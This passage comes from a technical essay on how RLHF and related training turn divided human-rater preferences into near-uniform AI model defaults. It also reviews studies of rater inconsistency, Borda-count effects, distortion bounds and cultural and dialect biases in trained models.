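There are reasonable arguments for designers setting the standard themselves. A company that openly does so keeps full responsibility for the result, and critics know whom to blame. Coyne also argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. It has no moral duty to consult anyone on whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, much as a newspaper can choose its own house style. A single policy also has a practical advantage, because raters who all apply it give the model a clearer target.

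The objection is that a few designers then decide for everyone, which Coyne acknowledges can be elitist and paternalistic. This objection matters more for decisions about which political questions a model refuses to answer than for decisions about tone, and more for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than for a small one.

For factual questions, evidence is a better basis than the designers' opinion. The designers have no special insight into whether a model gave the right dose of a drug, for example, so they should ask people who know. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a majority can be more reliable than any one of its members, but only if they are more often right than wrong. If five raters each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance,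 perhaps because nobody clicks the links, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

Evidence about a community works more like an opinion poll. If 60% of people find a song lyric offensive and 40% don't, the split is what a developer wants to know. Recording the lyric as "offensive" would hide the split, and removing the 40% for failing an agreement test would make the poll useless.

Giving raters the authority to decide suits questions on which reasonable people will keep disagreeing, because people who can't accept each other's answers may still accept a fair procedure for choosing one. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. A single contractor has no such authority. The group has to be representative, and the company has to agree in advance to follow its decisions, including those it dislikes.

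Coyne gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne would let representatives of the public decide, but they could then vote for a model that won't state a plain fact. Coyne allows for limits on what such a group may decide, but does not say what those limits should be.

Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different questions, because combining them can defeat the purpose of each. A company that wants to learn a community's standards should not remove raters for disagreeing with its staff. If it does, and then presents the model as reflecting the public's views, it appears to share responsibility for decisions it still controls.

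The early datasets don't fit the scheme neatly. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they listed these as one influence among several, including the preferences of raters and customers, and said they were not claiming that any of these groups was the right source. Coyne classifies Anthropic's project as evidence, since its raters used their own understanding of helpfulness and harm. Yet Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with the raters in a shared channel, which Coyne thinks made the raters' judgement less independent.

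### Ratings that people would not repeat

All of these roles assume that raters have a judgement to give, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, sometimes to be cooperative. Others form a view on the spot, and it changes with the wording of the question.

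Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

- **Non-attitudes** are answers with no preference behind them.
- **Constructed preferences** are views that a rater forms during the task, and that depend on what happens to stand out.
- **Measurement artefacts** come from faults in the task or from misreading it.
- **Genuine preferences** are real attitudes, though some are more settled than others.

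Their tests mostly compare raters with themselves, so no reference annotator is necessary. A researcher can show a rater the same item twice, weeks apart, change its wording without changing its meaning, swap the order of two answers, or ask about several items that involve the same value. A rater with a settled preference should answer consistently. These tests can't detect when raters consistently apply different meanings from one another. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.

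In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these figures don't show how common either type is among all ratings. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about, for example, a greeting.

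In the PluriHarms dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. To test the effect of wording, three pairs of prompts asked for much the same thing in different words. About 17% of the time, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about manipulating boron levels. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters as a group may not have agreed, since on average they scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second.

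Votes from raters who have no real opinion, known as non-attitudes, could mislead a developer who treats every vote as a preference. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A and the other 40 don't care and choose at random. A will get about 80 votes and B about 20, which suggests that a fifth of raters prefer B when none do. Anthropic's 2022 dataset left out comparisons in which raters expressed only the weakest preference. That may have removed some indifferent votes, but not those of raters who picked a strong option at random.

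### Does the filter remove noise or people?

The most striking result in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This did not come from repeating or rewording questions. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater $a$ and theme $t$

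$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{expected variance in random groups of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A low ratio means that a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split the raters at the median and repeatedly drew groups of five. They took each group's majority verdict on each prompt, counting scores above 50 as harmful.

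The paper's details cast some doubt on its headline figure. The majority changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters instead of all of them, and for 11 (7%) when they used only the less consistent half. Together these come to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. If it does, filtering out the inconsistent raters changes about one verdict in nine, not one in five. That would still be a large effect for a step that many people would regard as routine data cleaning.

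It is also doubtful that the ratio measures noise. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of very different severity, with most in the ambiguous middle. One person might rate five prompts about self-harm at 90 each, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as they become more dangerous. The second person has judged more carefully, but the first has the lower variance within the theme. A filter based on this ratio could therefore remove raters because they distinguished between more and less dangerous prompts.

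Removing inconsistent raters also tends to remove the more permissive ones. Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, so keeping only them makes the resulting standard stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. Permissive raters could equally be distinguishing more between mild and severe cases, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

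The filter does not seem to single out a demographic group. Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. The ratings themselves do vary with such traits, though only slightly. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse rated prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people rated them as less harmful. Traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and about 7% once the researchers allowed traits to interact. Most of the variation had other sources, including the prompts.

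Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown their filter improves a reward model. Their other proposal, repeating identical items, is safer because a person who changes their answer to the same question is not expressing a minority view. It is also cheap, since they estimate that repeating 5% of the items would cost $250 for a project with a $5,000 ratings budget.

### When written rules replace the rater

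With AI feedback, the reference becomes a written text and the model that applies it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the text is a set of principles.

Coyne sees this as a mixture of roles. The designers extend their judgement by writing the principles, while the model supplies something like evidence about what the words mean, drawn from the human text it learned from. Coyne thinks the principles in ordinary RLHF usually have too little detail to convey the designers' preferences, but this underrates the instructions that some human raters receive. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters had detailed guidance on when to prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly safer one.

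Developers have since made their rules longer and published them. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasoning instead of listing rules, and generally puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness when they conflict. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, sets out whose instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, a business and a user give conflicting ones. OpenAI said when it introduced the Model Spec that it intended human raters to use it as well. Some developers have also invited the public to help write such rules.

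Published rules make it easier to hold a company to its standard, because anyone can read and criticize them. But they don't fully determine the default, because two judging models may interpret a word such as "respectful" differently, just as reward models built on Llama and Gemma inherited different values from their base models. To understand the default, an outsider would need to know which model did the judging, how often it agreed with people, and who those people were.

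*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human raters, using human labels as the comparison. For subjective tasks such as judging hate speech, it warns that the majority's label may overlook the people the speech targets. It suggests giving extra weight to items that even one rater flags, or to the judgements of raters from minority groups.

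## How does training turn a divided rater pool into one default?

Suppose raters compare the gentle answer about the impossible deadline (A) with the blunt one (B). Group 1 makes up 70% of the pool and prefers A in 80% of its judgements. Group 2 makes up the other 30% and prefers A in 20% of its judgements. If everyone judges equally often, A wins 62% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62).

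The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but not the rater's identity, so it can learn only the pooled figure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that reproduces a 62% vote is ln(0.62/0.38), about 0.49. Neither group has this preference, since group 1's judgements alone would give a gap of 1.39 in favour of A, and group 2's would give the same gap in favour of B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices at once.

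At this stage the reward model still reflects the minority's preference, predicting that B will win 38% of the time. B almost disappears in the next stage, when the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses.

### From a 62% vote to a 99% default

The last stage of RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the model's drift from its starting point. The problem has an exact solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use to compare the raters' preferences with the trained model's:

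$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two answers, this means

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the exponent is 4.9. A becomes about 134 times as likely as B, so the trained model gives A 99.3% of the time. DPO has the same solution, so removing the separate reward model does not change the result.

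Training turns a modest majority into a near-certain answer because the penalty is small compared with the reward. Moving from an even mix to always giving A raises the average reward by half the gap, or about 0.24. The drift is ln 2, about 0.69, so when β is 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07, and the best mix gives A almost every time. When β is 1, the penalty for the same move is 0.69, which exceeds the gain in reward, and the best mix is 62% A. The objective does not reward the model for giving B to the people who want it.

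Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper shows that with two answers, training in effect raises each answer's share of the vote to the power 1/β, which is between 10 and 100 for these values. Even when β is 0.1, an 80% majority becomes a 99.9999% default.

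If the groups swap sizes, A wins 38% of the comparisons and the trained model gives B 99.3% of the time, although no rater has changed their mind. The table shows the results for intermediate group sizes, with β at 0.1 and equal starting odds.

| Group 1's share of the pool | Pooled vote for A | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 56% | 91.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
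| 40% | 44% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 38% | 0.7% |

The makeup of the pool matters most when the vote is close. If a developer recruits from group 2 until it makes up 40% of the pool, the model will still give A 92% of the time. If the pool exactly mirrors a population split 70 to 30, the model will hardly ever give B, so recruiting representative raters is not enough to make the model's answers representative.

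### What a larger β would do

Xiao and colleagues point out that setting β to 1 turns a 62% vote for A into A 62% of the time only if the starting model gives both answers equally often. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, training with a β of 1 raises that to just 15%, while a β of 0.1 raises it to 94%. A small β exaggerates the vote, while a large one preserves more of the starting model's answer frequencies, which didn't come from the raters' votes.

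Starting models usually favor some answers over others. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, the models were often far more likely to write one answer than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word makes a text less probable. If the starting model never writes an answer, that answer's probability stays at zero, however many raters would have liked it.

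Large values of β also limit what the model can learn. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on keeping reinforcement learning stable, treats β = 1 as a stress test in which the penalty discourages every kind of change. It found that a model could still collapse onto a narrow set of answers under ordinary penalties.

Slocum and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the drift penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second explanation. Xiao and colleagues show that without the penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give A every time. But Slocum and colleagues are right that β controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model. They propose a separate setting for each.

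Concentrating on the majority's answer is sometimes right. If 38% of raters chose the wrong dose of a drug because they misread the question, users would want the majority's answer every time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that overweighting the majority can remove noise, and that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's published dataset may be random error. The same formula applies whether the minority is mistaken or has different tastes.

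### How a third answer changes the winner

With more than two candidate answers, the one a majority of raters prefers can lose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data, such as a rater's group. They proved that fitting a single reward to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the other answers.

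Suppose a new pool of raters also considers C, a plainly rude answer. In this pool, 55% like tact and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45% like directness and rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the votes are as follows.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gentle) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (blunt) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
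| C (rude) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B wins, although 55% of raters prefer A to B. With equal starting odds and β at 0.1, the trained model would give B about 99.5% of the time. Without C, A would win, and the model would give A about 88% of the time. Including C therefore changes the default from A to B, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B.

This happens because no single set of scores can reproduce all three votes. The best fit puts B 0.53 above A and 1.52 above C, which predicts that B gets 63% of the vote against A and 82% against C. B actually gets 45% and 100%. The predicted and actual shares both average 72.5%, because the best fit matches each answer's average share even when the individual predictions are wrong. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

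*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, extends the result to cases where some answers appear more often than others. An answer's score then depends on how well it does against the answers it is compared with. In the example, B wins only if C makes up more than 10% of the candidate responses. If a model writes 20 candidates, A wins when one of them is rude and B wins when three are, even if those three are paraphrases of one another.

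Paraphrases matter because a language model writes the candidate answers and often produces many versions of the same one, so the number of versions may reflect the model's habits more than anyone's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

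The Borda winner, B, is a defensible default because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of the pool. Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, which is a reasonable way to choose a single default for everyone. Critics object that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Some developers use a different rule, perhaps unintentionally. When several raters judge the same pair, a developer may record only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so recording only the majority's choice changes the default to A.

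Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win. Raters would have to know which answers were in contention and coordinate their choices, which is difficult for contractors who see one pair at a time. This seems more plausible among users who organize to change a product.

### Strong preferences and hidden disagreement

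Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of satisfaction when an answer covers the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Covering the grant would raise average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that was equally likely to mention or omit the grant before training would mention it about once in a million answers afterwards.

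Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method, including Borda count, can always recover average satisfaction from such comparisons, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. They also found that the reward model does rank answers by their average value if hidden context affects every answer like the same kind of random noise. The ranking can go wrong when some answers matter much more to some people than to others.

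Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, predicts a spread of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and calculates the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

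where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that raters value the answer very differently. A single 62% vote could come from a small gap with little spread or a large gap with a wide one, so the method relies on comparisons with other answers to separate the two.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one part of the data and judged harmlessness in the other, but an ordinary reward model trained on both parts does not receive information about which criterion they used. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in predicted rewards came from differences between the answers' average rewards rather than the spread around each average. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but it fell to 0.53 when they combined the two, which allowed the method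 to detect the missing information without any labels.

The predicted spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers gave several models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The ordinary reward model, trained on the combined data, preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new method preferred it 32% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by their average predicted reward, but only 13% when they ranked them by the low end of their predicted rewards. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model.

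This is good evidence that the method can detect two conflicting sets of instructions, but weaker evidence that it could detect two groups of people, whose disagreements are often subtler. A wide spread also doesn't show who disagrees or why. Ranking answers by the low end of the spread protects people who would strongly dislike an answer, but it wouldn't necessarily help the low-income students, who need an answer that most users find useless.

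### How far training can fall below the best average

Gölz and colleagues measured how much average satisfaction a training method can lose. In their model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by their own Bradley–Terry formula. The parameter η sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. If they choose their favourite over their least favourite 99% of the time, η is about 4.6.

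The distortion of a training method is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for whichever population makes that ratio worst. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

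which is 2.34 when η is 4.6.

To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose that 19% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group chooses A over any other answer 99% of the time. The second group has only a weak preference against A, so it still chooses A 39% of the time. Every pair of answers then ties across the whole population. A would give an average utility of 0.19 and any other answer 0.08, but nothing in the votes distinguishes them.

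With no penalty for drift, RLHF's distortion is always above this minimum. Gölz and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed the square of the minimum, or about 5.5 when η is 4.6, but they did not prove that it ever gets that high. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. The proof uses an answer that raters see constantly but the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits the comparisons involving that answer at the expense of the others, so it misranks the answers that the trained model can give.

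The exponential result may not apply to ordinary training, where the starting model or a close relative usually writes the candidates. Gölz and colleagues do not settle that case. A mismatch between the candidates and the starting model is more plausible when a developer reuses another company's preference data, as Meta did with Anthropic's. The choice of pairs can also distort public leaderboards. LMArena fits the same formula to its votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the top model may not be the most useful on average.

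An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in an average vote. But it doesn't protect minorities. In both examples above, a majority prefers A to each rival, so Nash learning without a drift penalty would always give A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work on such alternatives is still in preprint and not settled practice.

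Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a guarantee about the whole population does not cover the groups within it. Their method uses what a service knows about its users to give different groups different answers, with a guarantee for each group. In the first example, giving A to group 1 and B to group 2 would raise the share of judgements that agree with the model from 62% to 80%. They tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This test is far simpler than training a chatbot, and the method depends on knowing which groups matter and who belongs to them.

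If the service can't identify its users, a developer can still set a limit on how much any group loses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to maximize average welfare within such a limit. Their approach assumes that the developer can measure each group's preferences separately and express them as weights on known features of the answers.

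### What real training does differently

All of these results describe a simplified version of training.

| Result | What it assumes | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| A 62% vote becomes a 99% default | Exact scores, equal starting odds and training that reaches the optimum | The starting model already favours some answers, and training may stop early |
| A single reward ranks answers by Borda count | Unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer | Each prompt has few comparisons, and one network scores all prompts |
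| Distortion has known limits | Users follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and each prompt stands alone | Raters guess, follow instructions and make mistakes, and lessons from one prompt affect others |

Stopping early weakens the first result but doesn't reverse it. A model that begins with an even mix and stops partway towards 99% will still give A more often than the raters voted for it, unless training stops very soon. The effect of β also depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained model as halving β, so the same β can have different effects in two projects.

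Real answers also vary more than A and B. A gentle reply can be written in thousands of ways, and the formula applies to each one separately. How often the model is gentle depends on all of them together, including how many the starting model tends to write.

Prompts may reveal some of the context that the theory treats as hidden. If people who like directness also write curt prompts, a reward model can learn to score blunt answers higher after curt prompts. People who like directness and people who don't could then both get the answers they want without anyone recording which group they belong to. This can't help when people from different groups write the same prompt.

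The strictest theoretical limits apply when each rater makes only one comparison. With only that data, a developer can't distinguish a pool in which nobody has a preference from one split into two halves with strong opposing preferences. Raters on paid projects usually make many comparisons each, and Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two per person are enough to work out which types of rater are in a pool and how common they are. But developers can use this extra information only if they record which judgements came from the same person, and standard reward modelling discards that link.

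Sharing one network across all prompts can also make a reward model rank an answer below one that every rater thought was worse, according to proofs described by Halpern and colleagues. This can happen because the same parameters have to fit many comparisons at once. If each answer had its own separate score, an answer that everyone preferred would always rank higher. The proofs don't establish how often such cases occur in commercial reward models.

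## Which defaults do trained models show, and do they come from the raters?

Training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred, but that doesn't show that any particular default came from the raters. Testing that requires measuring the default, then changing the raters while keeping everything else the same. Several teams have measured defaults, but far fewer have changed the raters, and the most direct experiment found that doing so had small effects.

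### Models' values compared with people's

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper in which Meta's researchers introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports the largest comparison. The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each prompt they chose three answers by hand, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, picked a favourite from these three answers and the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

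Seventy percent of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. For example, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

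A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country people clustered around the balanced answer, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

The researchers then let 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. A GPT-4o-based judge compared each reply with the balanced answer and scored it in the same way. This judge was right 80–91% of the time on the hand-chosen answers, whose values the researchers already knew. In English, all 21 models' answers were almost exclusively secular and self-expressive on average.

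According to the paper, the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of two dimensions, not the share who liked the models' answers. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more concerned with security than every model, or both.

Two features of the survey may exaggerate the gap. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default Llama answer, which was probably the most similar to other models' answers. Also, if the prompts were evenly divided, each person's score on a dimension rested on only about seven choices, so chance alone would have given some people extreme scores. Neither feature explains why 21 models from different developers all leaned the same way.

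Models gave less secular and self-expressive answers in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. One model can therefore have different defaults for users of different languages. These differences could come from the training text in each language or from the raters who judged the model's answers in that language, but the survey can't separate the two.

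### Why another study found a different match

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models and found what looks like the opposite result. The models most closely matched the opinions of less-educated people from the American South.

The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys on subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships. Elle gave each reward model 493 questions, paired each one with every possible answer in turn, and converted the resulting scores into shares that add up to one. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using

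$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_M(q),\,D_G(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_M$ is the model's distribution of answers, $D_G$ is the group's, and $N$ is the number of possible answers. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. For example, if a question has four answers, from "very good" to "very bad", and half of the model's distribution would have to move one step, the distance is 0.5 and the match on that question is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

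The closeness of the match depended mainly on which reward model Elle tested, but the seven models ranked the groups in a similar order (the average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders). They agreed most on the order of income groups (0.91) and much less on education (0.42), so the finding about education is less secure than the finding that people with incomes below $30,000 ranked high.

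The method may also favour groups whose members disagree. A reward model that gave every answer a similar score would come closest to the group whose answers were most evenly spread. This would fit Elle's finding that groups with more extreme political views ranked low.

Elle's result and Meta's can both be true. Elle ranked American groups against one another, and some group has to come first even if none matches well. Meta's researchers measured which way the answers leaned. Elle also scored ready-made survey answers, and a reward model may give a high score to an opinion that a chatbot would never give unprompted. Elle ran the tests in 2024 on reward models mostly from 2023. At least two of them, Starling and UltraRM, were trained partly on AI feedback, so their scores are weak evidence about human raters.

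Telling the reward models which group to represent made most of them match that group less well. Elle tested three additions: a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a question and answer about the person's background.

Elle found no common default on stereotypes. UltraRM did well on a test with questions such as whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb, some of which can't be answered from the information given. But on another test, it consistently preferred sentences that stereotyped people to sentences that contradicted the stereotype. So a reward model that does well on one test of bias may do poorly on another.

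### Dialect and personal advice

Reward models also seem to favour one variety of English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on African American English and what the researchers call White Mainstream English. The models were about 4% less accurate, on average, at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American English. They often scored such text lower than a mainstream equivalent and favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in African American English.

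This could have come from raters who disliked the dialect, base models that had seen little of it, or candidate responses that rarely used it. Mire and colleagues tested finished reward models, so their results can't distinguish these causes. It is a separate question whether speakers of the dialect want a chatbot to reply in it.

Models from different developers also tend to give the same personal advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotional control. Ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each dilemma, and 25 models gave advice on the dilemmas.

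Where people were evenly divided, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. The researchers then took one answer from each of ten models from different families. On average, at least 83% of those answers agreed, compared with about 62% for ten coin tosses. Someone who asks a second chatbot will therefore usually get the same recommendation.

When 80–90% of people agreed on an action, even the stronger models recommended the opposite in roughly 15–20% of cases. They sometimes encouraged people to show emotion when most raters preferred composure. In one dilemma, a manager was as frightened as the team about possible layoffs. Nine in ten raters recommended hiding the fear, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

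Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action. Without that instruction, models often avoid choosing, so these results don't quite measure defaults.

If each developer had used an independent sample of raters from an evenly divided public, some models would have ended up on each side. The agreement between models therefore suggests a common influence, such as similar text, similar instructions or some of the same raters, but it doesn't show which.

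### Raters can't choose an answer they never see

Meta's researchers tested the range of candidate responses as a possible cause other than the raters. Preference datasets usually get their candidates by sampling each answer independently, with some randomness in word choice. When the researchers sampled four answers per prompt this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Making word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

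They proposed negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. To do this, they asked one model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although the prompt named neither value.

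The researchers then tested whether the candidates affected what a model could learn, using prompts from the PRISM dataset and a GPT-4o judge in place of human raters. For each run they assigned the judge one value, such as tradition, and it chose whichever answer expressed that value better. This simulated a rater pool in which everyone had the same taste. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 86% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% on the other.

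They used these choices to train two sizes of Llama model in three ways: DPO, imitation of the chosen answers, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each of several answers to a prompt against the group's average. They also tried adding ten examples to the prompt instead of training the model. The judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's.

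| Candidate responses | How often trained models expressed the assigned value better than the original |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled independently | Close to chance |
| 21 models, sampled independently | Close to chance |
| One model, asked for diverse answers | About 70–90% |

This is strong evidence that candidate responses can keep a default in place. The judge had the same preferences in every row, but the model changed much only when the candidates were diverse. If a developer had hired only raters who preferred tradition and shown them the usual candidates, the model would probably have stayed about as secular as before.

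The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. A person might not notice the change as often. The experiment also doesn't show where the secular lean began. Developers had already trained the models that wrote the candidate answers, possibly including preference training, so earlier raters may have influenced the answers that later raters could choose from.

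Meta used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, a different group from the survey participants. They chose from four answers at a time. For the first prompt of each conversation, three answers came from the new method and one was an ordinary Llama answer. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can compare their judgments of the same answers.

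### What happens when the raters change

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people, almost all from the United States and Germany in similar numbers. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, chosen at random from a pool of 1,761. Participants scored each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings. A small model without safety filtering had written the answers, sometimes from an assigned point of view such as belief in patriarchy.

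Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. They also report that conservatives rated the answers 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from odds ratios, which compare the odds of giving a higher rating, so they make the differences in ratings sound larger than they were. If half of women's ratings called an answer toxic, about 45% of men's would. If half of liberals' ratings called an answer emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives' would, and if half of White participants' ratings did, about 59% of Black participants' would.

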